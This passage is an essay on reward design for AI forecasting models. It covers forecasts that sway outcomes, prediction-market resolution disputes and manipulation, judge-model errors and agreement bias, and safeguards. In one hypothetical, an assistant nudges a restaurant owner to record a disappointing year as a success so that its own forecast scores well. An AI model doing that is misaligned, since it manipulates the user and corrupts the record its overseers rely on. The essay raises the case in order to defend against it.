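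Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if training treats the outcomes as fixed while choosing a new report. For example, a developer could collect a year's outcomes, fit the model to them and repeat. If the model starts by telling every owner 90%, then 74% survive. It tells the next year's owners 74%, and 64% survive. The reports keep falling towards 50%, the accurate forecast.

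The same idea could work with GRPO. For example, the developer could sample reports of 50% and 100%, show the owner one of them at random, and score both against what happens.

| Report the owner sees | Chance of survival | Loss for 50% | Loss for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The accurate report now scores 0.10 higher on average. If each report had gone to a different owner and earned only the score from that owner's outcome, a report of 100% would have scored 0.05 higher than the accurate one. This protection covers only a single reply. If the developer rewards whole conversations, each with its own outcome, the model can again gain by influencing the user.

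Training on past events removes the reward for influencing outcomes, but a deployed forecast can still affect them. The training data doesn't show how people respond to the model's forecasts. A probability that is right for restaurants whose owners received no forecast may be wrong for a restaurant whose owner has just read one.

### Vague criteria and vulnerable sources

A model that can't affect an event still learns from a record of it, and that record can be wrong. Prediction markets provide good examples because people with money at stake look for weaknesses in the rules.

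In 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He then attended a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. According to 404 Media, more than $160 million in bets depended on whether that outfit counted as a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes" and, after a dispute, to "no". One trader complained that reputable news coverage had already settled the question and accused large voters of manipulation.

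The voters held UMA, a cryptocurrency token whose owners rule on disputed Polymarket questions. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, summarised by The Defiant (2026), found that at least 60% of active UMA voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. A model trained on these records would partly learn to predict how people with a financial stake vote.

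Disputes over what a market's terms mean are common. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". After US forces raided Venezuela to capture Nicolás Maduro, Polymarket said the raid alone did not count as an invasion. Some traders accused it of changing the bet's meaning afterwards, according to Quartz.

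Even a clear question can be resolved using an unreliable source. On November 15, 2025, someone edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. The map belonged to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, and Polymarket was using it to settle a bet on whether Russia would take the town. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the edit coincided with the bet's resolution.

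Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that traders had put $1.3 million into the market, which paid out before the map edit disappeared. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that the edit was unauthorised, but doesn't mention betting or give a motive. The institute told 404 Media that it objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets.

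People can also pressure a source. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. More than $14 million in bets depended on whether Iran had struck Israel that day, and the rules excluded intercepted missiles. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people asked him to change the report, circulated a fake reply from him, offered him money and finally threatened his life. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says he was frightened enough to consider revising the story. He left it unchanged and went to the police.

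Like a bettor, a language model in training has a stake in how the outcome is recorded, because its reward depends on the record. The risk is greatest when the user supplies the outcome. If the restaurant owner reports how the year went in another conversation with the same assistant, the assistant might encourage the owner to call a disappointing year a success because it had forecast success.

### Errors and bias in a model acting as judge

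Developers have too many questions to check each answer by hand, so they often use another model as the judge. Chandak and colleagues used one to decide whether a forecaster's answer meant the same as the answer from a news article. They report that two judges agreed on about 97% of responses, and that manual checks found the judges accurate in at least 95% of cases. The agreement between judges is weaker evidence than the manual checks, because two models can make the same mistake.

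That accuracy is good enough for many purposes but causes trouble for claims that are nearly certain. Suppose a judge records the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5% of the time, at random. If the true probability is p, the probability of a recorded "yes" is:

0.05 + 0.9p

A model trained on these records scores best by reporting 59% when the true probability is 60%, which hardly matters. But it also scores best by reporting about 94% when the true probability is 99%, and about 6% when it is 1%. If two medicines had a 1% risk of causing a serious reaction, for example, most of the reported 6% would come from the judge's mistakes.

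Random errors pull reports towards 50%, while a judge that favours agreement pulls them towards the answer the user hoped for. Suppose the judge can see that the owner hoped for a "yes", and wrongly records "yes" in 20% of the cases where the answer was "no". An event with a 30% chance then has a 44% chance of being recorded as a "yes", because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the owner had hoped for a "no" and the judge made the opposite mistake equally often, the chance of a recorded "yes" would be 24%.

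The scoring rule would work as designed and teach the model to report 44% to one owner and 24% to the other. The records would reintroduce agreement bias even though the reward has no approval term. Testing calibration against the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's reports would match them.

The obvious precaution is to hide the user's opinion from the judge, along with the model's forecast, as *Future-as-Label* did. With open-ended questions, the judge has to see the answer it is checking, but the developer can remove the surrounding argument, which might persuade the judge.

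### Protecting the record

The first safeguard is to fix the criteria, the source and the date before anyone makes a forecast. This prevents anyone from changing the question to suit the result, but the criteria won't cover every borderline case. A developer has an advantage over Polymarket here, because it can discard a disputed question without paying anyone. However, the discarded cases may differ from the rest. For example, a restaurant that closes and reopens under a new name is hard to classify, and a model that never trains on such cases may underestimate how often they happen.

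Using several sources helps if their errors are independent. If three sources are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority of them is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if two copy the third, the error rate is still 5%. In Fabian's case, an Indian news site had already repeated his report, so a resolver who counted both articles would have counted one reporter twice.

Responsible Statecraft describes an earlier case in which the institute's map of the war in Ukraine showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk just before a bet resolved, while two rival maps did not. A resolver who compared the maps would have noticed the disagreement. But the comparison would not have shown which map was wrong, because front lines are often uncertain.

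A developer can also have people recheck a sample of the recorded answers. This is more practical than the audits in Chan's model, because an auditor can find out whether a restaurant closed without knowing how likely it was to close. To look for agreement bias, the auditor should compare the judge's errors when users hoped for "yes" with its errors when they hoped for "no". If the auditor rechecks 200 randomly drawn cases of each kind, a difference between error rates of 10% and 2% would be hard to explain by chance.

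Staff should recheck a random sample of recorded outcomes. If they recheck only outcomes to which the model gave a low probability, they will correct recording mistakes that hurt its score and miss those that helped it.

Delayed scoring protects against brief errors. The institute removed the false advance before its next working day began, so a resolver who waited until then would not have seen it. The institute has since added a note to the map that shows whether the day's changes are final. But waiting also gives people more time to pressure a source, and the threats against Fabian came several days after the missile landed. A developer could save a copy of each source at a fixed time, compare it with a later one, and investigate any change before using the question.

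Even an accurate record can't show whether a forecast caused a restaurant to fail. To estimate that effect, a developer could recruit owners who agree to take part, withhold forecasts from a random group of them, and compare restaurant survival rates between the two groups. Scoring live outcomes would be fairly safe for the kinds of questions where forecasts made little difference. The difference could easily be large for questions about loans, leases or leaving a job, where the purpose of the advice is to affect a decision.
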